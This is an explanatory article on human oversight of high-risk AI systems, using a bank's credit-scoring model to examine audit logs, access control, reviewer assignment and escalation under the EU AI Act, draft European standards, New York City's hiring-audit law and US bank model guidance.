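# Audit logs, reviewer assignment and workflow controls in human oversight of high-risk AI

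## Logs, access, reviewers and escalation: the basic ideas

Human oversight of an AI system means people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Demand for oversight is strongest for high-risk systems, those whose errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. EU law uses "high-risk" more narrowly, for the categories set out in the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute. Such a system usually involves two organisations. The provider develops it and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. When a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

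One way to check whether a bank's lending decisions are safe is output-level testing, which measures what the model produces against data or a threshold, for example by checking its error rate or the share of men and women it approves. Another is to examine system-level controls, the arrangements around the model, such as logs, permissions, review steps and escalation rules. Even if a bank has tested its model thoroughly, it may have nobody able to stop a bad decision.

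### One loan application

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes how banks make these lending decisions in practice. A credit bureau supplies a score, which the bank's own model turns into a traffic-light rating. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow means the case is unclear and goes to a risk analyst. Most of these systems still use fixed if-then rules and adaptive AI is rare, but the controls would look much the same around a machine-learning model. Suppose the bank uses such a model, and an applicant on parental leave asks for a mortgage. Her income has dropped for a year and will probably recover.

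The first control is the audit log, a time-stamped record of events that software makes automatically, starting before anyone has made a judgement. People can use it later to reconstruct what the system and its users did. For this application, a useful log would hold the input data, the model version, the score, the colour, the name of each person who opened or changed the file, and any override, meaning a human decision that departs from the system's output. The European Banking Authority's consultation text, *Draft Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring*, would have banks keep loan data detailed enough for an audit trail and for tracking overrides of a score. Banks would also document what led to an approval and keep those documents for at least the duration of the loan agreement. A refused applicant has no loan agreement, so this minimum period does not cover someone the model wrongly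 turns down. Under the final guidelines, as Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model* reproduces them, banks with automated models should have measures that make inputs and outputs traceable and auditable.

Whoever runs the database that holds an ordinary log may be able to edit it. A tamper-evident log is built so that a checker can detect later changes to its entries.

The second control is access control, a set of software-enforced rules on who may see, change, approve or run something. In the banks that HIIG studied, front-desk staff can see the applicant's score but have no authority to decide clear cases, while risk analysts can decide the yellow ones. Somebody must also have permission to move the line between yellow and red. That permission is probably the most important, because moving the line redirects every later application near it. Under the EBA draft, an employee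 should have sole authority only over small and simple loans, and nobody should take part in a decision about a borrower with whom they have a personal or professional relationship.

Reviewer assignment is the rule that decides which cases people review, who reviews them, and how many reviewers each case gets. If the applicant's file comes out yellow, the rule sends it to one analyst. A red file goes to an analyst only if someone at the front desk pushes for it. For example, a business adviser told HIIG about parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker said to process the file by hand. Some organisations use the four-eyes principle, described in the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A second person either checks the first person's decision or judges the same case without knowing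 what the first decided.

The analyst now wants to approve the loan, but the bank's policy caps lending at a multiple of current income, so the file goes to a supervisor. This is escalation, which means passing a case from the reviewer first assigned to it to someone with more authority or expertise when a set condition is met. Under the EBA draft, a bank should define in advance when a decision moves to a higher level, and should document exceptions to policy for the audit trail.

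Software can also trigger an escalation if someone has built it to do so. TechDispatch gives the example of a welfare system that ought to alert a person when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. It also warns against assuming that escalation is automatic. A system may register high uncertainty about a case and still continue processing it because nobody gave it a way to hand the case over.

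### Before the decision, during operation, and afterwards

The analyst reviews the output before it takes effect. No money has moved and no refusal letter has gone out, so a correction does the applicant no harm beyond some delay.

Other people oversee the system while it runs by looking at many decisions together. Someone in the risk department might notice that approvals in one region have fallen by a third since Monday, which no single file would show, and suspend the model. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this systemic oversight. They separate it from the real-time correction of single outputs because it needs different people with different powers. Retraining a model, for example, is something a developer can do but a loan analyst can't. The two kinds of oversight still depend on each other, since an analyst who keeps seeing the same mistake needs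 a way to tell the developer.

Oversight after a decision relies on records. An auditor reads the log, someone re-examines an applicant's file after she complains, or the bank re-checks a sample of old decisions. Sampling takes little work, but it leaves most individual cases unexamined. If the bank re-checks a random 5% of its refusals, it can estimate how often it refuses people wrongly, but about 95% of the wrongly refused applicants will hear nothing. TechDispatch adds that the harm may already have happened by the time anyone looks, and recommends heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

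### What a reviewer needs

An analyst who has the file open may still be unable to help. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists worked on what makes oversight effective. The paper lists four conditions, which go back to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024).

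One condition is "epistemic access", or access to the relevant information. The analyst must know enough about the case and the system to see that something is wrong, and enough about the available remedies to choose one. This condition isn't met if the screen shows a yellow light and a number but doesn't show that a temporary drop in income produced them.

The reviewer also needs the power to intervene, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. They contrast it with "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. A software permission can also be a pseudo-option. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to override it. But according to TechDispatch, the advisers had excessive workloads and no clear guidance on when to override it, and some local managers discouraged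 or prohibited overrides.

Self-control is the reviewer's ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander.

The remaining condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk. This is harder to arrange than a permission. In an experiment by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with AI recommendations. They followed a system programmed for fairness as often as one without such programming. TechDispatch, reporting on the same study, adds that employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If the bank pays its analysts by loan volume,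 it should expect their reviews to lean toward approving loans.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much of each condition is enough. They use vague words like "sufficient" because a factory robot and a university admissions tool have different requirements. That seems right, although it means a bank can use the conditions to find gaps but not to certify that it has closed them.

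The controls can also undermine the conditions for effective oversight. For example, a reviewer may have to log a written reason for every override but not for an acceptance. Sterz and colleagues suspect that some reviewers will let a doubtful output stand because they fear having no good explanation to put in the report. A bank could ask for a reason in both cases. It could also have the analyst record a view before seeing the score, which keeps the score from influencing that view and leaves a record of the analyst's independent judgement.

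### The errors that remain

All of this bears on a quantity that output testing cannot supply. Suppose the bank runs N applications through the model and the model gets a share e of them wrong. That makes N × e wrong outputs. The assignment rule sends a share c of those errors to a reviewer. The reviewer catches a share d of them, and this share is the detection rate: of the wrong outputs put before a reviewer, the fraction that the reviewer catches. If reviewers correct what they catch, they remove N × e × c × d errors, and the number left is

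N × e × (1 − c × d)

plus any errors the reviewers add by overriding outputs that were right.

If a model processes 10,000 applications with an error rate of 2%, it makes 200 errors. With c = 0.6, 120 of these reach a reviewer, and with d = 0.5, the reviewer catches 60. The other 140 go uncaught, including 80 that no reviewer saw and 60 that the reviewer passed.

A test of outputs measures only e, so it misses c and d, which depend on the controls. A second bank with the same model, a better assignment rule (c = 0.9) and more attentive reviewers (d = 0.8) would let 56 errors through. A third bank with the same model but c = 0.3 and d = 0.2 would let 188 through. All three banks would get the same test result of 2%.

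The term for wrong overrides is easy to forget, but it can cancel the whole benefit of review. Suppose the 120 errors that reach the analysts are among 1,500 yellow files. The other 1,380 files are correct, and if the analysts wrongly override 5% of them, they create 69 new errors. The total is then 209, more than the 200 the bank would have had with no reviewers.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment with loan evaluators that showed a similar trade-off. The algorithm was already highly accurate, and evaluators improved on it in a small set of cases where they noticed that its reasons did not fit together. Disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the algorithm's main explanatory signals did not disagree with it much more often, but they more often chose the right cases to override. As a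 result, they rejected fewer qualified borrowers without a significant rise in risky approvals. Access settings determine what an evaluator can see, and in this experiment showing these signals improved decisions without any change to the algorithm.

The quantities also affect one another, so it is risky to adjust one alone. A wider yellow band raises c, but the same analysts then have less time for each file, and d will probably fall. A better model can also lower d through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias is most likely when a system performs well, because reviewers then have good reason to spend their attention elsewhere. Suppose the bank halves its error rate to 1% and the analysts relax, so that d drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Of the 100 remaining errors, 88 get through, down from 140 before the improvement. If d had stayed at 0.5,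 only 70 would have got through.

Measuring d takes some care because the figure organisations have available is usually the rate of agreement. TechDispatch reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate is consistent with any value of d from 0 to 1. The value would be 1 if the algorithm was wrong in 5% of cases and the officers overrode exactly those, and 0 if every override fell on a correct output.

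Planting errors is a more direct method. Airport X-ray systems project fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and record whether the screener reacts. A bank could plant errors in its yellow files in the same way. To estimate c, it would also need to know about errors in files that no analyst saw, so analysts would have to decide a random sample of green and red files themselves. Even then, a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank has to rely on the analyst's second opinion.

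### Three kinds of rule

Regulators can act on these quantities in different ways. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 article on AI risk regulation, Coglianese and Crum draw on distinctions that predate AI.

Some rules prescribe a particular measure. For example, the EU AI Act sets requirements for the statistical properties of training data. A similar rule for lending might require a human to review every refusal, which would set c to 1 for wrongful refusals but would not directly change d.

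Other rules require a result and leave the method open. For example, a car must pass a braking test whether or not AI controls the brakes. For the bank, the rule could limit the model's error rate or, more ambitiously, the errors left after review.

Management-based rules require an organisation to write a plan for finding and reducing its own risks, carry out the plan and document the changes. The organisation may also have to show all this to an auditor. Under such a rule, the bank might have to estimate c and d itself, and the auditor could ask how it did so.

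Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based rules because they think AI varies too much for fixed ones, though others disagree. A single statute can mix different kinds of rules. For example, the EU AI Act bans some uses outright but requires continuous risk management, logging and human oversight for high-risk systems.

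## The EU AI Act: duties to log, oversee and assign

The EU AI Act, published in July 2024, makes some of these controls compulsory for high-risk systems. A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring and credit scoring. The bank's credit model falls under Annex III.

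The duties described below do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final text, they will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. An Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and does not substantially modify it could therefore use it for years without these duties. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

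The amendment also narrowed the duties for some products. Orrick reports that machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that only a few articles apply to products in that section, and those on logging and oversight do not. For products in Section A, the Commission can limit the same duties where the sector's own law gives equivalent or better protection.

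### What the system has to record

Most of the EU AI Act's duties on logging and oversight are in *Article 12* (record-keeping), *Article 14* (human oversight) and *Article 26* (what deployers must do).

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. This duty falls on the provider, since a buyer such as a bank usually can't add logging to the inner workings of a finished model. The log must capture events relevant to three purposes.

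One purpose of logging is to identify when the system may present a risk or have undergone a substantial modification. Both terms come from product law. A product presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or other protected interests more than is reasonable for its intended purpose. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. For example, if the bank began using its credit model to screen job applicants, the log should help someone notice.

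Another purpose is post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects experience from systems in use to correct faults. The log must also help the deployer meet its Article 26 duty to monitor the system's operation.

All three purposes concern how the system behaves, but an auditor would also want to know how the reviewers behave. For the mortgage applicant on parental leave, a log could satisfy Article 12 by showing that the right version of the model processed her data and returned a yellow light. It might not record whether an analyst opened the file, for how long, or why the analyst agreed with the score. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match.

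Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep whatever logs are under their control. That will mostly be the software firm if the model runs on its servers, and the bank if it runs on the bank's own machines. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records already required under financial services law.

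Some harms take more than six months to discover. Suppose a company's hiring tool rejects an applicant in January, and she learns in September that it rejected nearly everyone over fifty. If the company kept its logs only for the six-month minimum, it deleted the January entries in July. She could argue, perhaps correctly, that six months was not "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a hiring tool, but the entries would already be gone.

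### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 also binds the provider, who must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It must also cover misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, if busy analysts will predictably treat every yellow light as a refusal, a warning in the manual is probably not enough.

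The provider can meet this duty by building measures into the system, by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or by doing both. A credit model might hold back a refusal letter until an analyst has opened the file, or the provider might instruct the bank to have a second analyst re-check a sample of refusals each week. An instruction is easier to adapt to the bank's staff than a built-in measure, but it is also easier to skip on a busy day.

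Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

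The list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues think effective oversight needs. Understanding the system and interpreting its output give the reviewer epistemic access, and being able to override the output or stop the system gives them causal power. But the list does not cover fitting intentions, so an analyst could have all five abilities and little wish to use them.

The wording on automation bias is also weaker than it may look. The provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system, but the Act does not require anyone to show that this awareness raises the detection rate. It may do so, but an analyst can also complete a training course on automation bias, describe it accurately, and still accept wrong scores as often as before.

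### What the deployer has to arrange

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the bank, competence would include knowing how lending works, and training would include knowing how this particular model fails. Authority means that an analyst can override a score without needing a manager's approval each time. The Polish employment advisers described earlier often had such authority formally but not in practice.

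"Support" is the vaguest of these words and perhaps the most useful. A regulator could read it broadly, to include enough time for each case or access to a colleague who understands the model, or narrowly, to mean only a help desk.

The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates. But Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities to do so. For example, the provider can tell a bank to review refusals, but the bank decides how many analysts to hire.

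Article 26 also requires deployers to escalate some problems outside the organisation. A deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. After a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act does not prescribe how an analyst should refer a doubtful file to a supervisor inside the bank, although the provider's instructions might.

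If financial services law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank meets the Act's general duty to monitor by following those governance rules. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the quality of monitoring then depends on rules that legislators may have written without AI in mind.

The deployer must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. Without this notice, the mortgage applicant might never know there was a score to challenge.

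The table sorts the duties by the type of control.

| Control | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Build in automatic logging; keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls | Tamper-evidence; for most systems, any record of what reviewers did |
| Access control | Build in ways to override and stop the system; protect it from outside attack | Give overseers the necessary authority | Who may change a threshold, or read and delete logs |
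| Reviewer assignment | Identify suitable oversight measures | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support | Which cases people review, how many reviewers each case gets, and how much time they have |
| Escalation | Design the system so that overseers can detect anomalies and intervene | Suspend a risky system; alert the provider and authorities | When a case moves to a supervisor |

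The right-hand column has large gaps. The Act sets no minimum number of reviewers for most systems. The exception is again remote biometric identification, for which Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match. The Act also does not cap a reviewer's caseload. If a bank gave one analyst 400 files a day, an authority could still object that nobody could oversee that many effectively or that the analyst lacked the necessary support. But the authority would have to base its argument on general wording, and the bank would have no figure to plan around.

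Tamper-evidence is missing altogether from Article 12, which requires the system to record events but not to reveal whether someone later changed the record.

The Act only partly covers access control. Article 15, on accuracy and cybersecurity, requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. That addresses hackers, but not employees with valid passwords. Orrick also lists access controls among the mandatory safeguards for organisations that process sensitive personal data to detect bias. Neither provision specifies who in the bank may change the boundary between yellow and red. The log should help to reveal a change large enough to count as a substantial modification, but by then the change would already have affected applicants.

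There is a reasonable case for leaving these matters open, since a surgical robot and a hiring tool don't need the same number of overseers, and a single figure in a statute would probably be wrong for one of them. The drawback is that the deployer controls both c, the share of errors that reach a reviewer, and d, the share of those that the reviewer catches, without having to choose a value for either.

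### The duties that concern outputs

The Act is more definite about testing the model itself. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life, which includes testing the system before it goes on the market against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. A provider that measures a 4% error rate and only then sets the limit at 5% has not really tested the system, because it already knew the system would pass.

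Article 15 also requires the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider must declare this level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, so a bank can compare two models before it buys one.

These duties leave room for weak tests. The Act sets no general error rate, so the provider chooses both the metric and the threshold. Suppose a credit model is wrong for 1% of men and 3% of women, and the test set contains equal numbers of each. Its overall error rate is 2%, so a provider that tests only against an overall limit of 2.5% will pass it despite the higher error rate for women. Still, the test produces a measured error rate, and a customer or an authority with suitable data can repeat the test and might get a different result.

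A system may also be less accurate at the bank than its provider declared. A model tested mainly on salaried employees could do worse at a branch where half the customers are self-employed. Article 26(4) partly addresses this by requiring the deployer to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

The provider's tests supply e, the model's error rate, but the provider has no matching duty to declare c or d. Article 9 does, however, require it to judge that the risk remaining after all its safeguards is acceptable. If the provider counts human review among those safeguards, its judgement depends on assumed values of c and d that perhaps nobody has measured.

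### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment showing that it meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Article 43 lets providers of most Annex III systems do the assessment themselves. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, particularly where the provider has not fully applied the relevant standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the sector's own law, which often involves an outside body.

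So a provider of credit-scoring software assesses its own logging, oversight design and accuracy. This weakens the contrast between the two kinds of duty, since nobody outside the company has to repeat the accuracy test either. The difference matters if an authority later investigates. The authority can re-run an accuracy test on fresh data, but it has to decide what "effectively" means before it can check whether people can oversee the system effectively.

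The deployer's duties are in Section 3, so the provider's assessment does not cover them. The market surveillance authority may check whether the bank has assigned competent analysts and given them enough support, and deployers must cooperate if it does. The Act does not require the bank to obtain a certificate for its staffing before using the model.

Under Article 99, providers that breach the requirements on logging, oversight, testing or accuracy and deployers that breach Article 26 face the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €40 million would pay at most €1.2 million. The 2026 amendment extends this rule to "small mid-cap" companies with fewer than 750 employees. The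 maximum fine for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

Each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies, so a police force or welfare agency might pay no fine for a breach that could get a bank fined.

### The drafts that would make the duties concrete

The term "effective" oversight is too general for an engineer to build from. In EU product law, the detail usually comes from harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity").

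In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. In October 2026, the two bodies published a standard on quality management, while the others were still in development.

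The draft European standard on logging is prEN 18229-1, Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It defines an event broadly, as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. By that definition, a missed review could count as an event. Its examples are mostly technical, such as changes in sensor readings, accuracy, security status or data quality.

Its definition of traceability is narrower. For the purposes of Article 12, logs should let an authority or provider reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it was operating like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system can meet both conditions even if its reviewers approve every output they see.

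The draft goes beyond the Act on retention. Providers would have to check whether the harm in each hazardous situation they have identified is irreversible. If it is, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For the hiring tool, this could mean keeping logs well past six months if a lost job opportunity counts as irreversible. The contents list also has a clause on log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy, and the draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. A tamper-evidence requirement could fall under those headings, but they do not establish one.

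prEN 18229-1 relies on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the engineering. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes the arrangement as two layers. The international standard supplies the technical specification. The European one fits it to the AI Act and includes the annex that links its clauses to the law, on which the presumption of conformity depends.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German electrical engineering association, summarises an earlier version of the international draft. In that version, routine operation, automated monitoring, and interventions by users or operators all trigger logging. Logging interventions would make overrides visible, which Article 12 does not clearly do. It might still miss an analyst who looks at a wrong score and accepts it, because accepting a score is not obviously an intervention. An auditor who sees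 only the overrides can't tell whether an analyst accepted a score after careful review or nobody read the file.

The same version covers user identities, where privacy permits, and the steps taken after an error, including escalation. It also lets each organisation's governance scheme determine who can read, write or delete logs. This addresses access control more directly than Article 12 does, although a scheme could presumably give one person all three permissions.

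Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. Its contents list, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards institute DIN, has headings for several matters that the Act leaves open. They include "Overload and conflict" and "Review of oversight assignments". Others cover the time available to react and cases where it is technically impossible for a human to intervene in real time.

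The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. For the bank, these might be an audit of last month's refusals, a warning when a file contains contradictory income data, and a risk officer watching approval rates during the day. The analyst who reads every yellow file before a decision is harder to classify, though a yellow light is arguably a kind of alert.

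Another heading covers limits on residual risk where the provider relies on the deployer to carry out oversight. Such limits might stop a provider from leaving the deployer to handle a serious danger with only written instructions. "Testing for automation bias" also has its own heading, separate from the one on awareness of it. The headings don't show how strict the clauses beneath them are. The clause under "Overload" could set a maximum caseload or only a duty to consider caseloads.

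None of the three documents appears to have harmonised status yet in December 2026. On 28 May 2026, CEN submitted prEN 18229-1 to its members for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, and it plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. DIN kept the German public enquiry on prEN 18229-3 open until 7 October 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. The international vote on its earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ended in February 2026, and Smith reported in June that the text had reached the final-draft stage. DIN's catalogue entry for the project, *Artificial intelligence*, also lists the European version as a final draft.

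CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, the two bodies may publish a draft without a formal vote if the enquiry on it is positive. They would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they use this route for the oversight draft, a good objection to the clause on overload might have to wait for the second edition, while providers already rely on the first.

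Few outsiders can follow this process closely. DIN charges from €105.20 for a copy of the oversight draft. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on how to comply is to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026).

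### Checklist or experiment

Even a finished standard would need a way to check whether oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, place the options on a spectrum. Their short workshop position paper offers an argument and reports no experiment of its own.

At one end, an auditor turns Article 14 into a checklist: someone has told the overseer about automation bias, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. This is cheap and companies already know how to do it, but it can fail to detect ineffective oversight. In the earlier example, reviewers at one bank caught 80% of the errors put before them and reviewers at another caught 20%, yet both banks could tick every item.

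Making the list longer has limited value. An auditor could add the skills a reviewer needs or the maximum length of a shift, but each addition would lead to more. It is also unclear how often the auditor should repeat the check, or whether evidence of failure should trigger a new one.

The method at the other end is an experiment, in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. The experiment directly measures the detection rate and wrong overrides. Researchers could also compare designs, for example by giving two groups of analysts different explanations of the same scores.

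Such a study requires far more resources. Langer and colleagues point out that someone trained in psychology or human-computer interaction has to design it and interpret the results. Results from one setting may not apply to another, and a new model version or a change of staff may require a repeat. They think reliable conclusions will often require several studies, and perhaps meta-analyses.

Suppose the bank wants to estimate d to within ten percentage points, and the true value is about 0.5. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of wrong outputs in the test, so n has to be about 100. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, analysts must review about 5,000 ordinary files to encounter 100 errors, which takes more than 800 hours at ten minutes a file. Planting 100 errors among 1,000 files cuts the work to about 170 hours, but analysts who encounter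 an error in one file out of ten may become more suspicious than usual.

A large bank can afford that, but a small employer with one hiring tool probably can't. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. This seems sensible, but a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, as it would for the bank that catches 20%. It might be better to choose the method by the size of the possible harm, and to use the checklist alone only where a missed error is easy to correct.

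Some requirements are hard to test with either method. To score a reviewer, the experimenter has to know which outputs were wrong, and for fairness there is often no agreed answer, because different definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. "Understanding" a system's limitations is also hard to measure. Langer and colleagues expect problems until there are testable standards. Small companies may avoid AI because they can't tell whether they comply, while others may defend almost any arrangement, after the fact, as the best one possible.

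Article 14's duties fall on the provider, who can test a screen on volunteers but doesn't know how many files a bank will later give each analyst. The bank does know, but Article 26 doesn't expressly require it to test its analysts. A provider could therefore honestly report a detection rate of 0.8 from rested volunteers who had ten minutes per file, and the bank could then give the same screen to analysts who have ninety seconds.

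## Hiring tools in New York City and models in American banks

New York City regulates hiring software mainly by requiring measurements of its output. Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and put into effect in July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit but contains almost nothing on how people should supervise the software. American bank regulators took the opposite approach. Their guidance, first issued in 2011, covers who should check a bank's models and how much authority those people need, but sets no error rate that a model must meet.

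### What a bias audit measures

An employer in New York City may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, a summary of the audit is on the employer's website, and candidates have received notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the text leaves unclear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

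The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, set out how auditors calculate it. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor finds the share of applicants the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

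If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 0.20 and 0.15. The ratio for men is 1, and the ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

Some tools only give scores, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a disparity at the employer's cut-off. If men and women are equally likely to score above the median, the published ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% and most of them are men.

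Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US federal agencies, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, and keep using the tool while complying with the city's law, though other discrimination law would still apply. Illinois has gone further, with amendments in force since January 2026 that prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

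Local Law 144 does not require a log of individual decisions or a trained reviewer. Applicants can ask for a human alternative, but the employer must provide one only if another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. The audit measures only the tool, so the impact ratio stays the same even if a recruiter rejects half the women the tool recommends.

### Who decides whether the law applies

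The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly as cases where the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn by people or from other evidence.

Suppose two employers license the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and experience 20%, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't, even though both employers' applicants might get identical scores.

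Employers make this judgement themselves, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge it. The output test therefore depends on how much discretion the recruiter keeps in the hiring process, which no one outside the company can easily check. A recruiter may officially weigh three criteria but simply follow the score when busy.

### Looking for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as if they were looking for work. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, going through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

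Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice about the tool, and only 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

The study can't establish whether the 5% publication rate reflects mass evasion. An employer with no audit online might not use a covered tool, might not know about the law, or might have an audit it prefers not to publish. It might also send its notices only to people who apply, which the students didn't do. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". Even after counting the employers that comply, outsiders can't work out how many break the law, because they don't know how many it covers. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides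 little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

The reports the students found looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But an employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, based on one $1,500 violation a day, and a discrimination case can cost far more. They could not prove that employers hide bad results, but they cite a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024) by Groves and colleagues, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. Several of the auditors interviewed had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8.

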